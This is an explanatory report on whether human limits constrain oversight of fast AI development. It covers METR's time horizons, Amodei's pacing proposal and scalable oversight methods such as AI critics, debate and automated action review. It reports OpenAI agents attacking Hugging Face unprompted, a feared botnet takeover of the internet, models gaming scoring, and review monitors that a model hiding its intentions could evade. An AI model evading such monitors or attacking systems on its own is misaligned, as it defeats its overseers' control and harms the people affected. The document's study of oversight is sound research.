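# Human limits on the oversight of fast-moving AI development

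## What it means for human limits to constrain AI oversight

Overseeing an AI system means noticing and judging what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. Overseers once dealt mostly with single outputs, such as a credit score or a flagged X-ray. Companies now also run AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. A company can get more of this work done by buying more computing power, but checking the work still depends on people, whose number and working hours grow far more slowly. This raises the question of whether human limits now determine how much oversight of AI is possible, or whether something else does, such as bad design, weak incentives or lack of access.

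Figures from OpenAI suggest that AI use can grow faster than the human effort available to oversee it. *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. The heaviest tenth of users were at $23,000 or more a day, about double September's level. Safety and alignment had the largest absolute rise in human effort of any major research area at OpenAI, and the working weeks that staff recorded there rose 77% between January and September. In percentage terms, the median researcher's AI use therefore grew almost as much in one month as staff time on safety and alignment did in eight. The comparison is rough, because dollars of agent use and weeks of research are different quantities, and only part of safety research involves checking what agents do.

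*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more fully, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. It adds that people need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. The paper judges oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding level of success is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. A more demanding level is to catch and override the system's errors, and the hardest is for person and system together to do better than either would alone.

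Oversight happens at three levels. The person running an agent approves or refuses its commands and reviews the result. The staff of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, watch for problems across thousands of such sessions, test new models and decide whether to release them. Evaluators, regulators, courts and legislatures outside the company form the third level, and they depend heavily on what the company chooses, or is legally required, to show them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a case at this third level. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before the report was published, saying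 it was proprietary.

### Finding the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the limit that currently sets how much oversight is possible, so that loosening the others would add little. Take an imaginary company where agents propose 1,000 code changes a day, half from its own agent and half from a supplier's. A change counts as checked only if a reviewer reads it, has the record of what the agent did, and can block it. The company employs ten reviewers, each of whom can read 20 changes a day with care, which makes 200. It holds full records for its own agent's 500 changes and none for the supplier's. The reviewers can block 800 changes; the other 200 are urgent fixes from the supplier that go live by themselves. The number of changes the company can check is the smallest of the three figures:

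checked = min(time, records, authority) = min(200, 500, 800) = 200

At first, the main constraint is reviewer time. Opening the supplier's logs would not help, because the reviewers cannot get through the records they already have. If the company hires forty more people, the fifty reviewers have time to read all 1,000 changes, but they can check only 500 because they cannot see what the supplier's agent did. The main constraint is now access to records. If the supplier then opens its logs, the number checked rises to 800. The reviewers can read the remaining 200 changes and may well spot what is wrong with them, but those changes go live regardless. The remaining constraint is the reviewers' authority, which neither more staff nor more data will increase.

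The test of whether a limit constrains oversight is whether loosening it, while leaving the others alone, changes the amount of oversight. Without an experiment, there are still symptoms to look for. A growing queue or falling minutes per case points to a shortage of time. Reviewers who keep sending cases back as impossible to judge probably lack access, and many warnings that nobody acted on suggest a lack of authority. For outside readers of METR's report on Anthropic, the limit is clearly access, since adding more readers would not reveal the redacted text.

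Real cases are seldom this clear, partly because easing one limit can compensate for another. Suppose a better display cuts the time each of the original ten reviewers needs to read a change from 24 minutes to eight. They can now read 600 changes a day with no new staff. Either human time or the old display could count as the original constraint, and much of the disagreement over AI oversight is about which description is more useful. The arithmetic also leaves out differences in how well reviewers read each change.

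### Four human limits

"Human limits" is a loose phrase for at least four things, and a cure for one can leave the others where they were.

Sustained attention is the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. A person with plenty of time and the right information on the screen may still miss the one bad event in a long run of harmless ones, and hiring faster readers does not fix this.

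Time limits how much a person can read, and METR's work is a small-scale example. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes about 1,000 runs, which in theory need only a day. But software flags runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring, several people check the flagged runs, and the whole process usually takes one or two weeks. Some of the delay comes from broken equipment and tasks that need repair, not from reading. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them.

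Limited understanding is a different problem, because a reviewer may read every line attentively and still be unable to tell whether it is right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score roughly 65%, while the best AI system scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. The article also argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI is taking over that practice. However, the test scores measure how well people and AI answer questions, and a person can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced.

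Oversight is limited by how quickly groups can make decisions. One engineer may notice and correctly understand a problem within an hour, while the company or government that has to act needs weeks or years to agree. For example, Mother Jones describes requirements for independent audits of AI companies as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress.

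Much of the thinking about such limits goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. Economic models of his day assumed that a decision-maker knows every option, foresees what each will lead to and picks the best. Simon objected that real people know only some of the options, foresee the consequences poorly, and have neither the time nor the mental capacity to compare them all. He called this condition bounded rationality. Under it, people search only until they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. A reviewer with forty changes in the queue is satisficing if they approve whatever passes the automatic tests and looks normal. This is reasonable when time is short, but it lets through errors that the tests miss and that look normal.

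In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) applied the argument to organisations. He argued that information consumes attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018), a reader's notes on the talk, adds that information places a greater burden on the person who receives it than on the person who supplies it. Simon concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By that rule, an AI monitor that reads a thousand logs and passes on ten leaves people more attention for oversight, while an agent that attaches a long report to every step uses up that attention, even if the reports are honest.

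Managers also steer attention inside a firm. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, list control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that guide it. A shortage of attention to safety may therefore reflect what the firm rewards as much as how many hours its people have.

### The pace of AI

How hard these limits press depends on how fast the work is growing. The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that links the chance of success to the time a person needs:

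P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In March 2025, the time horizon of a leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about an hour. The original estimate was 56 minutes, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised it to 60. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

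A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. The model itself needs less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An overseer can therefore receive such work well before any human colleague could deliver it. METR's older tasks had automatic scoring, but in an ordinary office somebody has to find out which results are wrong.

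The two end points come from different sets of tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on the older set were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Changing the task set can shift the estimates considerably. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The published figures also don't match exactly, since a one-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months from March 2025 would have reached about 47 hours by November 2026.

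Outside analysts have found METR's time horizon trend more reliable than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long human experts take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a single model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

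The discount is larger for everyday work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is much closer to three hours than to 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and gets task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Agents that struggle with messy work are further from running large projects by themselves, but they also leave more mistakes for overseers to catch. The 46% success rate at OpenAI is up from 23% in March, so agents are getting better at everyday work too.

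People who accept these numbers still disagree about what to do. Some think human oversight cannot grow nearly this fast, so developers should slow gains in AI capability until safety work and outside checks can keep up. Others expect AI to do much of the checking, so that a limited number of people can supervise systems more capable or more productive than themselves. A third group thinks people could oversee far more than they do now if companies designed the work better and had stronger reasons to take it seriously. A fourth group thinks human slowness also holds back AI development, which would leave overseers more time than the benchmarks imply.

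## The case for slowing AI development to the speed of oversight

The argument for slowing down starts from the difference in speed between AI development and oversight. AI now does much of the research that produces better AI, so capabilities improve faster than they did a year or two ago. Safety research, testing and public debate benefit less from AI because more of that work consists of people reading, judging and reaching agreement. Oversight therefore falls further behind each month, and will continue to unless it speeds up or developers slow their capability gains. Supporters call this deliberate slowing "pacing".

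Some hypothetical numbers show how quickly a gap can open. Suppose AI help lets capability research run at 2 times its old speed and oversight at 1.3 times. If both speeds stay constant for a year, then, counting in months of work at the old speed:

added lag = 12 × (capability speed − oversight speed) = 12 × (2 − 1.3) = 8.4 months

Capability researchers get through 24 months of work in that year and overseers through 15.6. Slowing capability research to 1.3 times its speed before AI began to help would stop the lag from growing, but overseers would still be 8.4 months behind. For overseers to catch up within another year, developers would have to slow capability research to 0.6 times that speed. This calculation assumes that each month of capability progress needs a month of oversight work, which may be too much or too little.

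The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as 80,000 Hours reported in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

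METR's 80% estimate partly answers criticism of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper on the same subject. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not separated the gains due to AI from those due to more computing power, more data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the company had shown only faster coding under human direction. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, however, because of Anthropic's redactions.

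The 1.3 figure has weaker support, since METR measured capabilities and not oversight. Some evidence suggests that the human part of the work is slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck in June as AI wrote more of Anthropic's code. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, also struggled to keep up. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and by October Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had announced an update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Neither example measures the speed of oversight as a whole, so the real gap could be much narrower or wider than 8.4 months.

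### Amodei's proposal

The best-known case for pacing is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its extreme form, AI systems would build ever more capable successors without human involvement. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so people have less and less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

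The other reason was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned with its developers' intentions could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

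By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training and technical progress continue. Amodei thinks the outright pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense at the time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all of these things, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

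This is a good point about alignment research, but it applies less well to oversight. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to hire staff, draft laws and train evaluators, none of which required a model capable of hacking. Amodei himself now lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Anthropic has committed on its own to embedding outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, within the company. They would have ongoing access much like an employee's, and would check whether Anthropic follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Any agreement to slow down depends on something like this, because otherwise a company could claim to be slowing down while it kept developing unreleased models quickly.

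METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were separate from this scheme, but they give an idea of what it could achieve. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have worked that out from the public report. But the public does not automatically learn what evaluators see. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

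Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei's later proposals partly answer this objection because they would legally require evaluators and let the government block a model's release, but a legislature would have to pass them.

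The plan also asks frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei had already complained of slow political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and he wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation catches up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though Amodei expects verification to be hard.

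### The measures of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. At present, a new model can speed up work on its successor as soon as it is ready. The waiting period would delay this feedback loop, giving staff and evaluators two or three months to study the model first.

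Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The six-week training delay may change very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic sustained it, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, the delays would grow to about two months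 for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are highly uncertain.

The six-week delay amounts to only a few days largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. In the hypothetical year above, stopping all capability research for six weeks while overseers kept working would cut the added lag from 8.4 months to about 5.6. The objection that one company's delay changes little therefore holds for this delay, but a delay that covered more of the research would do more. The estimate also leaves out any security and alignment work Anthropic's staff do during the six weeks, which could be a lot or very little.

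### How companies would use the time

Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause in 2023. He would now spend such time on "operational excellence", alignment, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), as Mint reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that the time gained by a slowdown would go to safety work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses how the company divides its computing power. Safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that share held during a slowdown, most of the computing would still go to other research. Doubling the share to 12% would take only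 about a sixteenth of the computing used for other research and development. So if safety teams mainly lack computing power, Anthropic could help them a great deal without slowing down much.

Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate and points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing, Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If expert time is what limits that research, more computing would add little, but extra months would help.

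The disclosure also includes a figure that complicates the pacing argument. Safety work used about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research, twice its overall share. Safety researchers may already rely on AI relatively heavily, which would make it less clear that their work speeds up more slowly than capability research. One week at one company is weak evidence either way. That week also came before Amodei's call to slow down, and Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing, so later figures should be more informative.

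### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In July 2026, an open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier developers described this pressure. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints it in full. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the option to exist, but did not yet call for anyone to slow down.

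Competitors responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with it and said his company would also accept embedded evaluators, Outlook India reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse but would not stop the feedback loop, because Anthropic's acceleration comes from models it has not released. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

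Governments were less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and shut the country out of AI governance. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with the call, The Indian Express reported. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train AI and has a financial interest in their buying more.

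The White House has since made small progress on related measures. Amodei credits it with an accord that advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and with a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. Neither slows AI development, but both could make a later agreement easier to check.

Amodei's answer to the worry about China is to slow its progress by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding models against theft, and stopping rivals from copying them by training on their outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the American lead is big enough to allow for reasonable precautions. This could work while the lead lasts. But the Global Times complained about the same export controls that make it safer for American companies to slow down, so the controls may make China less willing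 to join a slowdown.

### Demands for a full stop

Some people think pacing asks for far too little. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks development should resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

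Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Much of this dispute is about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough to make a large difference, as Amodei believes, the United States might be able to slow down for that long without China catching up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align AI that far surpasses people. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on this view an international agreement is probably necessary. Neither side can test its estimate in advance. If Lifland's is more accurate, the most important part of Amodei's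 plan is the agreement with China, which has made the least progress so far.

### How long human limits have to last

The argument for pacing does not depend on human limits being permanent, because only the difference between the two speeds matters in the formula above. Overseers can improve every year, with better tools and more staff, and still fall behind if capabilities improve faster. If oversight doubled in speed, the lag would stop growing without any slowdown in development, although overseers would still have to make up the months already lost.

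Permanent limits on human oversight would weaken the case for a temporary slowdown. If people could never learn to oversee more capable systems, an extra year or two would only delay the loss of oversight, and it would make more sense to demand a lasting ceiling on capability. Amodei and Lifland both assume in their plans that oversight can improve but needs time, though Lifland assumes a much longer wait.

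How long a slowdown should last depends on how quickly oversight can catch up. The most obvious way to speed up oversight is to use AI for more of the checking. Someone who expects that to work within a few years can still want developers to go slower until it does.

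## The case for using AI to extend human supervision

A fixed number of overseers can cover more work if machines do the first reading and bring people only the questions that need a human decision. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Its supporters agree that people can't read everything AI agents produce, but think they don't need to. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's AI code reviewer, Maja Trębacz described the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

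Checking work is often easier than producing it, which is one reason for optimism. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. A programmer has to make code work for every input, while a reviewer can reject it after finding a single input on which it fails. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reviewer only a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, and it still found a large share of the serious bugs that the code's writers had confirmed. With less computing, however, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

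AI checking can also grow with computing power, as AI output does. A company that pays for ten times as many agents can pay for ten times as many AI reviewers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models judge 90 AI-written patches, or small code changes. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, did 270 reviews for $23.30, about nine cents each. When they raised its effort setting from low to high, which uses more computing power, the share of wrong patches it accepted fell from 67% to 45%. These were hard cases, since every wrong patch had already passed a standard set of tests.

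### Four ways to share the checking

Task splitting relies on people being able to judge a small piece of work even when the whole is too big for them. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, described one version on the podcast AXRP (2021). A developer first trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task, hands pieces of it to that model and combines the answers. The developer trains a second model to imitate the person and model working together, and repeats the process with larger and larger tasks. If every task splits into ten pieces, three rounds cover a job of 1,000 pieces, though the person never handles more than ten at a time. People still decide how to divide the work, supply the judgements that the models imitate, and check that the pieces fit together.

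An AI critic leaves the work whole and looks for flaws in it. OpenAI trained an early one in 2024, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. The company's current reviewer comments on code changes after reading the surrounding code and running tests. A person decides whether each comment is right and what to do about it. Because that takes time, Trębacz and colleagues want only comments worth the interruption:

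value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes six minutes, and a false alarm loses trust equivalent to ten more minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 30 − 6 − 5 = 19 minutes. One with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 6 − 9 = −9 minutes, so engineers are better off without it. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will leave out some real bugs in exchange for comments that engineers trust. An AI critic helps engineers achieve more with each minute of attention, but their attention still limits what the critic can achieve.

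In a debate, two models argue until they reach a point that a person can settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. The models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large code change. One model writes the change, and a second model claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second model disputes only the step that relies on a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version.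 The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They explain the promise of debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can only do quick calculations can answer only easy questions alone (the class P). If someone supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check but may be slow to find, like a giant sudoku (NP). With a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

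A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as counting the prime numbers up to a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. For the numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 rounds.

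Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation has s elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of each step, Bob points to one that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The logarithm is the length of Bob's pointer, and the other three bits are the disputed result and its two inputs. A calculation with 10,000 steps needs about 17 bits, and one with a million needs about 23. But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, so PSPACE is a poor guide to which real systems people could supervise.

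Automated screening lets most cases through without human involvement and passes the risky ones to a person, a step known as escalation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent can do little damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a separate AI reviewer judged them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the refused cases the agent found a safer way to continue, which left three questions for a person. People also write the rules and decide what counts as risky.

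In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped, for instance by weakening security settings. It offers little protection from a model that hides its intentions, which can make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues recommend also monitoring the model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

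### Human minutes for a 10,000-line change

Dr. Dobb's describes a study at the network equipment company Cisco in which engineers reviewed code best at about 300 lines an hour or less and became far less effective after about an hour. At 300 lines an hour, 10,000 lines take 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 one-hour sessions. The table compares this with the four AI methods, and all its figures except the reading speed are assumptions.

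| Method | What the person does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | Reads 10,000 lines at 5 lines a minute | 2,000 |
| Task splitting | Checks how 50 parts fit together (2 minutes each) and reads two parts of 200 lines in full | 180 |
| AI critic | Judges 20 reported flaws (6 minutes each) | 120 |
| Screening | Reads the 300 lines marked as risky | 60 |
| Debate | Settles one disputed point | 10 |

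Each part has 200 lines because engineers in the same study found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than that at once, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The figure of twenty flaws is a guess based on Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which reports an average of 7.5 findings for changes of more than 1,000 lines. Debate takes the least time partly because the table includes only one dispute; ten disputes would take 100 minutes.

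Time spent reviewing with AI help does not give the same assurance as reading every line. Someone who reads every line has at least a chance of noticing any flaw, but with AI help, no human looks at most of the flaws that the AI misses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, considers it too early to rank debate against other methods for working agents.

### Monperrus and Ronacher on AI review

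In *The End of Code Review* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that AI should review nearly all the code that AI writes. Many companies let agents write code but require a person to approve it. Monperrus thinks this provides little assurance, because human reviewers often miss deep errors and tend to approve AI code that looks right and passes its tests. As agents work faster, more code waits for review and people read it less carefully. In a later blog post, Monperrus summarizes the argument as a rule: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He proposes that independent agents do the routine reviews and that people step in when an agent is unsure, when a change is risky or introduces a new architecture, and when the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

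This argument is persuasive where human review has already become a formality, because little is lost by replacing it. But Monperrus presents no new experiment, and recent tests of AI reviewers are discouraging. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains, mainly because they built on mistakes they had missed. When models had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Telling agents that hidden tests had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the share of completed chains to 59%.

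The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment did better. Across all the models and effort settings, they rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, so a rejection was more informative than an approval. If one patch in six is wrong, as on the benchmark that supplied these patches, about one in nine of the patches that such a reviewer approves will still be wrong. At a price of a few cents, the review is well worth having as a first filter, but it is a weak basis for dropping human review.

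Four months before Monperrus's paper, the software developer Armin Ronacher raised a different objection in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). Ronacher agrees that machines should review machine-written code before any person sees it. But he argues that machines cannot be accountable, so the people who are accountable must be able to understand what they approve. If output keeps growing, they will end up rubber-stamping changes that machines made and reviewed overnight. When people can't keep up, Ronacher suggests limiting incoming work, as one open-source project does by automatically closing code proposals from people it doesn't yet trust.

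This objection would stand even if AI reviewers became much more accurate. Emre Kazim, whose company sells AI-governance software, offers a possible answer in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). On this view, people remain accountable for the system of checks and its results without having to understand each output. An airline's managers likewise answer for its safety without inspecting every bolt. That is reasonable when the managers know how often their inspectors miss something, but companies seldom know this about AI reviewers. Ronacher admits that accountability might move upwards in this way but does not see how.

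Frontier developers also want to use AI for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and AI already does some of the safety research at Anthropic. If AI can invent and test better methods of oversight, oversight could speed up along with capability research, which would reduce the need to pace AI development.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when such research is split into small tasks, some of the tasks still require judgement. For instance, someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a newer model is scheming against its developers. Experts may disagree, and a wrong decision could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting still helps if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, but nobody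 yet knows how often they can in safety research.

### Who checks the checker

Anyone who relies on an AI reviewer needs to know how often it is wrong, which requires correct answers to compare its judgments against. *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in getting those answers. Tests supply some of them but miss bugs. Better answers require either the careful checking that the AI reviewer was meant to avoid or a stronger AI judge, whose accuracy must also be measured.

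Shen and colleagues ran into this problem too. They used a strengthened set of tests to decide which patches were wrong, then rechecked all 90 verdicts and changed 11. AI agents did much of the rechecking, and each of the three authors went over 30 patches. Even then, 32 of the 55 patches they counted as wrong may have failed a test for something the original request didn't require. The AI reviewers' scores may therefore be too low.

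The regress does not have to go on forever, because some checks need no judge. Computers can detect whether a program crashes and verify some proofs. People can also inspect a random sample of what the AI approved. If they find no errors in 300 changes, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all approved changes contain an error they would recognise. At 24 minutes per change, this takes 120 hours whether the AI has approved 10,000 changes or ten million, so the human effort stays the same as output grows. But showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes ten times as long, so sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. It also cannot reveal errors that people would miss.

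Monperrus's main remedy for mistakes by an AI reviewer is to use several, perhaps built on different models, and require them to agree. This works best if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 92% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict about 98% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers, asking which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 93.3% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges, where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

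effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three opinions were therefore worth less than one and a half independent ones. Scalable oversight often needs the kind of judgement used to choose between AI answers, although this task differs from reviewing code.

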